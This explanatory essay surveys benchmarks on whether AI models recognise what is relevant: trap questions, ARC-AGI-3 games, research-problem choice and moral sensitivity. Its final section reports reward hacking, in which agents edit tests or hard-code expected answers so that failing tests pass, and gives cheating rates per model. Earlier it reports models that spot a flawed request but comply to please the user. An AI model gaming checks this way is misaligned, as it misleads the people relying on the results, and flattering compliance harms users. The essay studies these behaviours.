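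Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, while eight models stayed below 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, avoided it in only 14.4%. Choosing between two ordinary actions is evidently a different skill from telling a user that a request makes no sense. Models avoided the trap less often when an item contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues selected the items to cause failures, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They had a strong model attempt each draft. If it failed, the draft was a candidate for the benchmark, and if it avoided the trap, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute scores.

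Often a model noticed the trap and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of cases, went ahead without mentioning any difficulty in 28.6%, and recognised the difficulty but still did what the user asked in 44.0%. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it noticed the trap, but this omits the cases where it noticed the trap and straightforwardly refused. Including them lowers the figure to about 60%.

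A model that describes the holes in the spoon and then calculates the number of trips has recognised the relevant fact, so its failure differs from overlooking the holes. It may give the fact too little weight, or its training may have made it avoid disappointing the user.

Wu and colleagues retested four models on cases of this kind. When they pointed out the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models have. This is probably right for these cases, but the models had already shown that knowledge by mentioning the trap the first time. The experiment leaves out cases where a model went ahead without noticing anything, where one would expect to find missing knowledge.

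Some gaps may be harder to notice because an answer is easy to calculate anyway. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem that asks how much money Jones makes but omits the price. When the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that it can't work out the total. When the question adds an invented price of $3, the model multiplies it by 14 and answers $42 without comment. The second answer is defensible, since a user who writes "given that" may want the model to assume the price. But the example suggests that a model notices a missing fact more readily when it can't produce an answer without it. This may also apply to the car wash question, where the distance of 50 metres is enough to produce an answer.

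### Do better prompts help?

Jo tested which part of a prompt would get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recommend driving to the car wash. When given only the question, this time with a distance of 100 metres, the model failed in all 20 attempts. When Jo added facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, it succeeded 6 times in 20. When Jo instead told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, it succeeded 17 times without any extra facts.

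Success seems to have depended on how the model stated the task. In all 17 successes, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described it in terms of the person. Stating the goal as moving the car put the hidden constraint into the text, where it could influence the rest of the answer.

This improvement was fragile. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the same instructions worked in all 100 attempts on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when Jo put them inside the prompt of a real job-interview coaching product, which ran to more than 60 lines, the model succeeded in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

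Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In one trial run, it began with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that one has to drive the car there. But answering too early can't be the full explanation, because by Jo's scoring, 33 of the 40 answers never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The longer prompt usually stopped the model from working this out at all.

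Jo never removed the constraint, so the successful prompt might only have made the model more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100 by telling four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps, which resembles Jo's method, raised its selectivity by 0.04.

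Listing the conditions raised the proportion of the 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 got right every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100 it lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04, because the model began to apply more constraints that weren't there. Telling models to imagine that the most salient thing in the question was unavailable lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity much more, from 0.84 to about 0.53. Wu and colleagues report large gains on SaliTrap from telling models to check whether a task is feasible, but every SaliTrap item contains a trap, so a model that treated every question as a trap would also score higher.

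Grading can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100 questions and told it which constraint each scenario was about. On questions from which they had removed the constraint, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Newer models

Li and colleagues tested models available in July 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones. Nobody seems to have published CORE-100 or SaliTrap results for the newer models, but *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them in November on 77 practical tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. The tasks include needs that a user would expect an assistant to meet without being asked. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice about the cold.

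Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each completing 54.55% of the tasks to the required standard. Huang and colleagues divided each task into parts and looked at why answers lost marks on them. Four of the best systems lost marks for missing an unstated need on 16.5 of every 100 parts, compared with 22.3 for six cheap systems. Most of the best systems' deductions, for any reason, were small.

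One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to holidaymakers, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property would have to be legally eligible, but didn't check whether local rules allow short-term rentals of whole houses. If they don't, the state of the market is irrelevant. This resembles the car wash problem, but a mistake here could cost more money. A human adviser in a hurry could make the same mistake.

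In a little over half of these cases, the best systems found the point but either left it out of what they delivered or put it where the user was unlikely to see it. One user asked for official wage figures for software developers. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the figures also cover quality-assurance staff and testers, but didn't mention this in its table or summary. In the other cases, the point appeared nowhere in the system's messages or searches. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the systems catered for needs that the user didn't have, so these results can't show whether newer models are also more selective.

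### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Models that fail the car wash question almost certainly have the facts they need. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed Jo's bare question 20 times, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 cases. The follow-up question nearly gives the answer away, but it doesn't say that a car has to be present to be washed, so the model must have supplied that fact itself.

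In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman, three of the researchers behind CORE-100, looked for this knowledge inside two open models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to tell whether a constraint applied. The probes were 94.5% accurate in Qwen3-14B and 88% accurate in GPT-OSS-20B. But prompts with and without a constraint also differ in wording, and the probes may have picked up the wording.

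The same researchers then recorded each model's internal activity on a prompt that stated the constraint, and copied that activity into the model while it processed the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 on average and had little effect on questions without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, it did almost nothing. The researchers take both results as evidence that the models have the knowledge but don't always use it when deciding. That is plausible for Qwen3-14B, although the experiment only shows that the model can use a constraint once someone has stated it. Another possibility for GPT-OSS-20B is that the probe detected something the model never uses.

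In most of these failures, the model seems to have the knowledge but not apply it. The evidence is strongest for the car wash question and for the SaliTrap cases where a model mentioned the trap and complied anyway. It is weaker for cases like the Asheville cabin, since nobody tested whether GPT-6 Sol knew the local rules, although it could have looked them up. Models that recommend driving to buy a gift card make a different mistake, because they know about the constraint but apply it where it is irrelevant.

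Failing to apply knowledge is at least as serious a fault as lacking it. Dennett's first robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon but was blown up because it didn't connect this with its plan. Recognising what is relevant is largely a matter of making such connections, so models that fail the car wash question are failing to recognise what is relevant. But some models make the connection reliably, and others make it once they have written down the goal. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms can't recognise relevance, and it suggests that training and the order of reasoning account for much of the difference between success and failure.

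## Can AI find a goal nobody has stated, or choose a problem worth solving?

Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash has at least said that they want to wash the car. Often nobody has stated the goal. A visitor at an unfamiliar ceremony has to work out what everyone there is trying to do, and a scientist between projects has to choose a problem to work on next. The visitor's task is easier to test, because the people at the ceremony already have a goal, so the visitor's guess is either right or wrong.

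### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games that test whether a player can work out an unstated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions meant to show how far AI is from matching people, launched it in March 2026. The foundation has published 25 games and keeps the other 110 private so developers can't prepare their systems for them.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, and then sees how the grid has changed. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or what completes a level. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player has to rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the test, a language model starts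 with a prompt of five short sentences, which includes "Your goal is to win" but doesn't explain what counts as winning.

The score depends on how quickly the player works the game out. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful human player needed and a is the number that the model took. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1% for that level. It gets nothing for a level it doesn't complete, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every game, using twice as many actions as a person, would therefore score 0.25 × 1/15, or about 1.7%.

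At launch the leading models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The Foundation contrasts these scores with people's ability to solve every game, but this only means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

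Early on, the models often failed because they didn't see what a discovery was for. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Foundation's review of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, the player has to copy a small picture in the corner by lining up a bucket and dipping it. Opus 4.7 had found the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the key that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never connected either with the picture. In another game, GPT-5.5 noticed something like a paddle and bricks and guessed that it was playing Breakout, an arcade game, but this salient resemblance had no bearing on how to win.

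Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows OpenAI's models on the private games that the Foundation uses to compare companies' systems.

| | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | not reported |
| April–May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not reported |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
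| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model needed the adapted harness to reach that score and got 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 did better on the standard harness, with about 80%.

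### What the adapted harness supplied

The standard and adapted harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only its visible replies, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. OpenAI complained in July that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to figure out the game afresh at every move. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

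OpenAI's own harness kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long records instead of cutting them off. On the 25 public games, which are easier, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth. The Foundation at first defended its simpler setup. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, it replied that leaving out each company's special settings kept the comparison fair. Since September it has published both scores.

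Neither of OpenAI's changes gave the model any information about the games. The model still had to discover the rules and the winning condition, and the adapted harness let it keep what it had discovered, as human players do without trying. So the score of 100% seems to be fair evidence that a model can find the unstated goal of a game like these.

The standard harness also tests whether a system can decide what to write down before it knows what will be relevant. A player who doesn't yet know the aim of a game can't be sure whether to record the colour of a block or its position. The systems that lost track of the *Demeter*'s captain while reading *Dracula* had the same problem. GPT-6 Astra coped by inventing a shorthand. One of its notes used a few symbols to record the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. GPT-6 Astra still scored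 between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but never below 96.7% with the adapted harness.

A harness can supply more than memory. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists tools, how planning is organised and how code is used to carry out a strategy among the things it can control. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness seems to have contained a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so its designers had supplied some of the relevant facts.

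The 97.1% indicates that Opus 4.6 could read the grid in that game once it had a suitable strategy. This is some evidence against the idea that models failed early on because they couldn't see the grid properly. *DiG-bench* (2026) treats that as a serious possibility and examines it by rebuilding five of the games as short strings of text.

### Does this refute the claim about algorithms?

Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms can't pick out what is relevant unless their rules already contain it. A newly invented game that people can handle is close to the kind of case that could count against this view. They could have predicted that programs would stay well behind people on such games, but the leading programs caught up in a little over five months. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted harness used fewer actions than the median person who had completed the level.

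The scores make it hard to maintain that programs can find a winning condition only when someone has told them what it is. A defender of that view could still attribute the scores to practice. A company can generate thousands of games that resemble the public ones and train a model on them, and the Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. It tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games differ from the public ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their models practised, so the scores don't show how a model would do on a kind of game that its developers had never thought about.

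The games are also small worlds, designed with fixed controls, a definite way to win and an immediate signal when the player completes a level. The Foundation calls the goals "closed-ended" and doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as having general intelligence. The model's prompt indicated that there was something to win. A person who comes across a strange machine in a field doesn't have that information, and might reasonably decide that the machine isn't worth investigating.

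### Working out what a user wants

Most people who use AI don't signal progress the way a game does when a level is complete. They may say nothing until the work is finished, and by then the system may have spent hours on the wrong thing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews new models, says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with "what did the user want me to do". This is one reviewer's impression, though he adds that most of the feedback he has seen is negative. His criticism is striking because the same model found the goal of every ARC-AGI-3 game.

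Mowshowitz suggests part of the explanation when he says the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. In a game, completing the level is both the sign of success and the player's goal, whereas a grader's approval is only a sign that the user would be satisfied. A model that has learned to look for such signs could do perfectly in games and still add three unwanted features to someone's spreadsheet.

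A system that is unsure what a user wants can ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested how well coding agents do this. They had a language model rewrite real bug reports as vague summaries, then compared agents given the full report, agents given only the summary, and agents given the summary and allowed to question a simulated user who knew the missing details. Asking questions helped considerably, but the agents were poor at telling vague reports from complete ones, so they often didn't know when to ask.

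A model that can solve a problem may still not know what to ask when a necessary fact is missing. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang removed one necessary fact from each problem and had models choose, from several options, the question that would supply it. The models did well on primary-school arithmetic, but on logic and planning problems they chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time. They sometimes picked the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

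These two studies used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones probably ask better questions. Asking good questions is a form of recognising relevance, because it requires picking out the one unknown that would change the answer. Suppose a program is booking the cheapest train to Leeds for a woman whose father is having an operation there at two. It could ask whether she has to arrive before the operation, or whether she prefers a window seat. Both questions would clarify her wishes, but only the first could keep her from missing the operation. An agent that asked every possible question would include the right one, but she would give up on it and book the ticket herself.

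### Finding problems

Asking helps only when somebody already has a goal. Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, two psychologists at the University of Chicago, studied what happens before that, which they called problem finding. *The Creative Vision* (1976) describes an experiment in which they showed 31 art students a table with 27 objects on it and asked them to arrange some of the objects on a second table and draw them. They set the students no problem beyond that. Some students took a few objects and started drawing almost at once. Others handled many objects, chose unusual ones and kept changing the arrangement.

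Art experts then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more before drawing tended to produce drawings the experts found more original, though not more skilful. About seven years later, these students had also tended to do better as artists. The group was small and the link with later success was modest, but the study suggests that finding a problem is a different skill from carrying out a solution.

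Omeonga wa Kayembe makes a similar distinction between problem-seeking and problem-solving in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*. The paper denies that AI can seek problems, but its evidence is the titles and other details of 157 YouTube videos about AI. These can show what people say and worry about, but not whether a machine can find a problem. The argument therefore rests on the claim that problem-seeking needs a body, which resembles the enactivists' claim about intrinsic goals.

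Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's measures don't settle that claim, because a program could also examine many options, prefer unusual ones and delay committing to one. This behaviour wouldn't be enough, since a robot could pick up all 27 objects and put them down again without finding a problem. The researchers needed experts to judge which drawings were original, and testing whether an AI system chooses good problems would also require some kind of judge.

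### Solving physics problems and judging proposals

AI systems are now very good at solving problems that someone else has prepared. Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, which they released in October 2026. Each was well defined, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3.

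The same is true of much harder problems. Faisal reports that, in the ARC Prize team's view, AI showed in 2026 that it could exhaustively work through open problems "once they are formalised". The team's examples include Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture in 1859 and David Hilbert put it on his list of important problems in 1900, so people already knew it was worth working on.

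Baig, Joren and Benton tested that kind of judgement in *TASTE*, in August 2026. They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked whether each model preferred the same proposal as experts did. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human.

The test has only 92 pairs, so tossing a coin for each would match the experts on between 40% and 60% of them about 19 times out of 20. The best model's score is at the top of that range, so it may have been little better than chance. The human score is well above the range. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. A score slightly below 50% would probably be due to chance. A model that reliably scored far below 50% would have to be detecting something the experts respond to and preferring the opposite.

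GPT-6 Astra got almost every physics calculation right, but its successor showed no sign of sharing the experts' view of which safety research to do. This shows that skill at solving problems doesn't automatically bring this kind of judgement with it. The two tests covered different subjects as well as different kinds of task, so they can't show that choosing problems is always harder for AI than solving them.

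### What agreement with experts can show

Agreement with experts is a reasonable thing to measure if their choices help predict which research will turn out well. Experts have seen many projects succeed and fail, and a model that shared their preferences might have picked up some of what they learned. But the model could also agree with them because both favour fashionable topics or a confident style. The estimate of 77% for humans also implies that people disagree about roughly a quarter of the pairs, so a model that matched every label would have to be copying the opinions of the particular experts who supplied them.

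Disagreement with experts is also hard to interpret. In *TheoPhysEval*, several of the model's answers looked wrong at first because they differed from the human solutions, but the model had found errors in those solutions. The physicists could check this by redoing the calculations, but there is no equivalent check for a choice between two research proposals. If a model chooses a proposal that the experts rejected, it may have poor judgement or it may have identified something they missed, and its score is the same in both cases.

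A more direct test would be to give a model pairs of proposals written after its training ended, record its choices, carry out both projects in each pair on a small scale, and later check which had led to something that other people used. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi did roughly this when they traced their students after seven years. The test would be slow, and it would need many pairs because a project can fail through bad luck or poor execution. But unlike a test of agreement with experts, it could show that a model was right when the experts were wrong.

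Even that test would leave out a large part of problem finding, because somebody would already have written the proposals. A scientist rarely chooses a project from a list of two. She may notice an odd measurement that nobody else has thought worth explaining, and the question arises because she noticed it.

### Letting a system pick its own tasks

Some researchers have tried to build systems that choose what to work on next. One simple method is to favour tasks on which the system is improving. If its success rate on a task is changing, it is probably learning something, whereas it can't currently learn anything from a task that it always or never completes. This method works badly when there are endless tasks that differ only slightly. A system that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make progress on collecting two, then three, then four, and never learn to do anything else.

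Zhang, Lehman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *OMNI* (2023), which adds a judgement of whether a task is interesting. They argued that nobody has managed to write a formula for interestingness that a learning system won't find a way to satisfy with something dull. Language models have absorbed a great deal of text about what people find interesting, so the researchers used one as the judge. One of their tests used Crafter, a simple survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. The method works in these steps:

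1. The system tracks the agent's success rate on each task and calculates how quickly it is changing.
2. It lists the tasks that the agent already does well and asks a language model which of the remaining tasks would be interesting to learn next.
3. It gives interesting tasks a weight of 1 and boring ones a tiny weight, such as 0.001, and multiplies this by the agent's rate of progress.
4. The agent practises a task chosen at random, with a higher product making a task more likely to come up.

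Suppose an agent is making progress at a rate of 0.2 on collecting seven pieces of wood and 0.1 on making a stone pickaxe. If progress alone determined the choice, the agent would be twice as likely to practise collecting wood. But if the language model labels the wood task boring and the pickaxe task interesting, the rates are multiplied by 0.001 and 1 respectively. The results are 0.0002 and 0.1, so the agent is 500 times as likely to practise making the pickaxe. In the researchers' tests, agents trained this way learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or by progress alone.

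The researchers wrote the list of tasks in that experiment. In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes the code for new tasks, and a check on interestingness rejects tasks too similar to earlier ones. This is closer to problem finding, because the system can produce a task that no person had thought of.

The sense of what is interesting still comes from people's writing, but a doctoral student also learns from supervisors and published work which questions are worth asking, and we don't say that the student's choices belong to someone else. The quality of the models' judgement is a more serious worry. Almost anyone can see that learning to make a new tool is more interesting than learning to collect a seventh piece of wood. The *TASTE* results suggest that language models are a much less reliable guide at the edge of a research field, where people disagree and little of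 the relevant judgement has been written down. A system that relied on such a model to choose its research problems might work for months on variations of whatever the model's training text made sound exciting.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test something of this kind. According to Faisal, it intends to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that can't be solved without new ideas.

### What a solved problem is for

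On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is mathematicians' real goal.

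The history of mathematics gives this some support. Fermat's Last Theorem, a seventeenth-century claim about whole numbers, has almost no uses. It was worth working on because the nineteenth-century mathematicians who failed to prove it had to invent ideas that became a large part of modern algebra. In 1976, by contrast, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases. The proof settled the question, but it disappointed many mathematicians because it gave them little idea of why four colours are enough.

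The contrast doesn't show that AI solutions must be like the map proof. A machine's proof may contain new ideas, and people can learn from it as they do from one another's proofs. How much they learn depends partly on whether anyone makes the effort to study it, and a company that wants to show what its model can do has less reason to do so once the proof is correct. Companies, like everyone else, notice famous problems more readily. If the goal is understanding, the relevant question is what people would learn from working on a problem, and an obscure one may be the better choice.

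## Can AI see what matters morally, and does it act on what it sees?

People need a sense of what matters to choose a worthwhile problem, and they also need it in many situations where they aren't looking for one. Suppose Ethan, a volunteer for a cat rescue, visits a home to check whether it would suit a cat. It is a warm day after rain, and he can hear a train and some dogs barking. Boxes cover the floors. The family's three young children are thin, have holes in their clothes, and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat. He also tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else.

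Ethan went there about a cat, but most readers will worry about the children, whose parents may be neglecting them or may just be poor. A morally relevant feature of a situation bears on what someone ought to do, whatever goal brought them there. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out such features. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) used Ethan's story in *Discerning What Matters* to test whether language models have this ability.

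### What a ready-made dilemma leaves out

Researchers usually test models' moral reasoning on short dilemmas. In one, a technology reviewer called Emma must decide whether to criticise a product that might harm its users, or keep quiet and stay on good terms with the company that makes it. The dilemma includes few other details, so a model could hardly overlook the harm.

Kilov and colleagues point out that the writers of such dilemmas keep the details that matter and leave out irrelevant ones, such as the weather and the furniture. They use verbs that carry a judgement, such as "steal" and "lie", and usually end with a question that presents a choice. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so a model can do well by treating everything in the text as important. The salient details in these dilemmas are also the relevant ones, so a test of moral sensitivity has to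 separate salience from relevance.

### Published dilemmas and new stories

Kilov and colleagues first gave 12 published dilemmas, including Emma's, to six models available in early 2025 and to 22 members of the public. Each model and person had to name up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, give reasons, recommend an action and say what else they would want to know. The public gave four to six answers to each dilemma, and the researchers kept the best one. They then showed pairs of answers to 590 other people, who chose the better answer on each of the five tasks.

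The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from head-to-head results. If two competitors have scores a and b, the chance that the one with score a wins is

1 / (1 + e<sup>b − a</sup>)

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for naming relevant features, compared with 0 for the public, so judges would prefer its list to the public's about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than the public at this, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

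The researchers then prepared 12 new stories, including Ethan's, from an unpublished collection. They removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant ones. In one story, a dying woman asks her grandson to have her life support switched off, and the text also mentions her blue hair and the white walls. The same six models answered, along with another 22 members of the public and 12 moral philosophers, and 586 people judged the answers.

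The table shows how often judges would prefer each model's list of relevant features to the public's. "No clear difference" means the gap was not statistically significant.

| | Published dilemmas | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
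| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Half of the models now did worse than the public at naming relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing them. No model differed clearly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models' main weakness seems to have been noticing the relevant features.

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", but the differences are fairly small, and the judges often disagreed. About eight people judged each pair, and on average 73% of them chose the more popular answer. If they had all tossed coins instead, the figure would have been about 64%.

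The cause of the drop is also unclear. The new stories had plainer wording and more distractions, they couldn't have been in the models' training data, and different members of the public answered them. Since the scores only compare models with the public, a model's score could have dropped because this group gave better answers.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Noticing what matters in everyday situations may not depend on training in philosophy, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a better answer, which would also make their verdicts on the models less reliable.

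### The same case with and without distractions

Comparing models with people is expensive, and it is becoming less reliable because some people use AI to answer online surveys. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI contributed to as many as 45% of responses. Using a language model to judge the answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers would have to assume that the judge already had the ability they wanted to measure.

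The researchers therefore tested whether a model's answer stayed the same when irrelevant details changed, rather than whether it was right. They call this a test of invariance. If such details change what the model identifies as morally relevant, it is responding to something it should ignore.

The MORPH-1K benchmark consists of 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 wrote. The cases cover 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. In one case, the Patel family gathers every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to use a paid agency instead, partly because the ritual often pressures the same women into unpaid work. Her father says the tradition holds the family together.

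Each case also comes with three kinds of distraction:

- An unrelated short story comes before the case. It may be unpleasant, neutral or pleasant.
- The case itself contains irrelevant details. Anika works as a nurse, a clock ticks, and a spoon taps a glass.
- An unrelated conversation with a chatbot comes before the case.

The researchers compared a model's answers in these steps:

1. The model lists the morally relevant features of the plain case three times, and the researchers merge the lists. They do the same for the version with a distraction.
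2. Another model turns each feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Features with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. For each feature in one list, the researchers find the closest match in the other list. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as their directions diverge.
4. They average these figures over all the features, then repeat the comparison starting from the other list.

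Even lists for unrelated cases overlap, since many mention honesty or harm. To find out how much, the researchers compared lists from 500 pairs of unrelated cases. The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, and they treated each model's average as its floor.

All eight current models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stayed well above their floors, averaging 0.80 to 0.86 with every distraction. A much smaller model from 2024 fell to about 0.61 or lower in several conditions, so the method can detect at least some failures.

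In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and distraction, the distraction changed how many features the model listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items. They accept that some changes may be real moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

This worry is justified because an average can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the Patel case, and the ticking clock makes it leave out the burden on the women. If the other nine features have a similarity of 0.86 and the missing one drops to 0.61, the average is (9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835. That is far above the floor and within the ordinary variation between cases.

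A more basic limit is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it misses the burden on the women both with and without the clock, its answers will match perfectly. Kilov and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by giving the same generic list every time. The floor partly guards against this, because generic lists would also resemble each other across unrelated cases. It doesn't catch a model that gives sensible, specific lists and always misses the same kind of thing. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on plain cases, but those mostly involved older models and ready-made dilemmas.

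### How far the newer result changes the picture

Kilov and colleagues present the MORPH-1K result as more optimistic than their earlier one. The new result gives good reason to think that irrelevant detail no longer badly misleads the leading models, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would notice the children in Ethan's story.

The Patel case states that the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work, and GPT-5.4 was instructed to write scenarios with a clear moral tension. Adding a spoon and a clock produces something like Emma's dilemma with irrelevant details. In Ethan's story, no sentence states that anything is wrong with how the children live, and the question about the cat draws attention away from them. A model has to work out for itself that thin children in torn clothes may need help. The difference is similar to that between ignoring an extra sentence in an arithmetic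 problem and realising that the car has to be at the car wash.

The models were also more than a year newer, and MORPH-1K includes no human answers, so it can't show whether models have caught up with people. One could test both models and people on two versions of Ethan's story. The house would be equally untidy in both, but the children would be thin and ragged in the first version and plump and well dressed in the second. A model that had noticed the children's condition should raise concerns about them only in the first. This would measure selectivity, so a model that raised concerns about every child would do badly.

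### Cheating on a task

All these tests require a model to say what matters in a story. Kilov and colleagues call this analytical competence and say that we can't infer from it how a model would behave in practice. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) draw a broader version of this distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, separating what a system can be seen to do from claims about its moral competence. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sincerely judge that they ought to do something and feel no pull to do it, but models can describe a problem and carry on regardless, as some did after noticing the holes in the slotted spoon.

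Much of the evidence comes from AI agents that cheat. A programmer who asks an agent to make a failing test pass wants the program to work, but the agent can instead change the test or write a program that only returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets the score without doing the task. It usually violates the evident intent of the request, and it may mislead someone who relies on the result.

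In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often models cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

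Another test, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also found cheating rates that varied widely between models, but the rates were much higher. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok reached 78%. Both sets of figures depend heavily on the test scenarios, so they don't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

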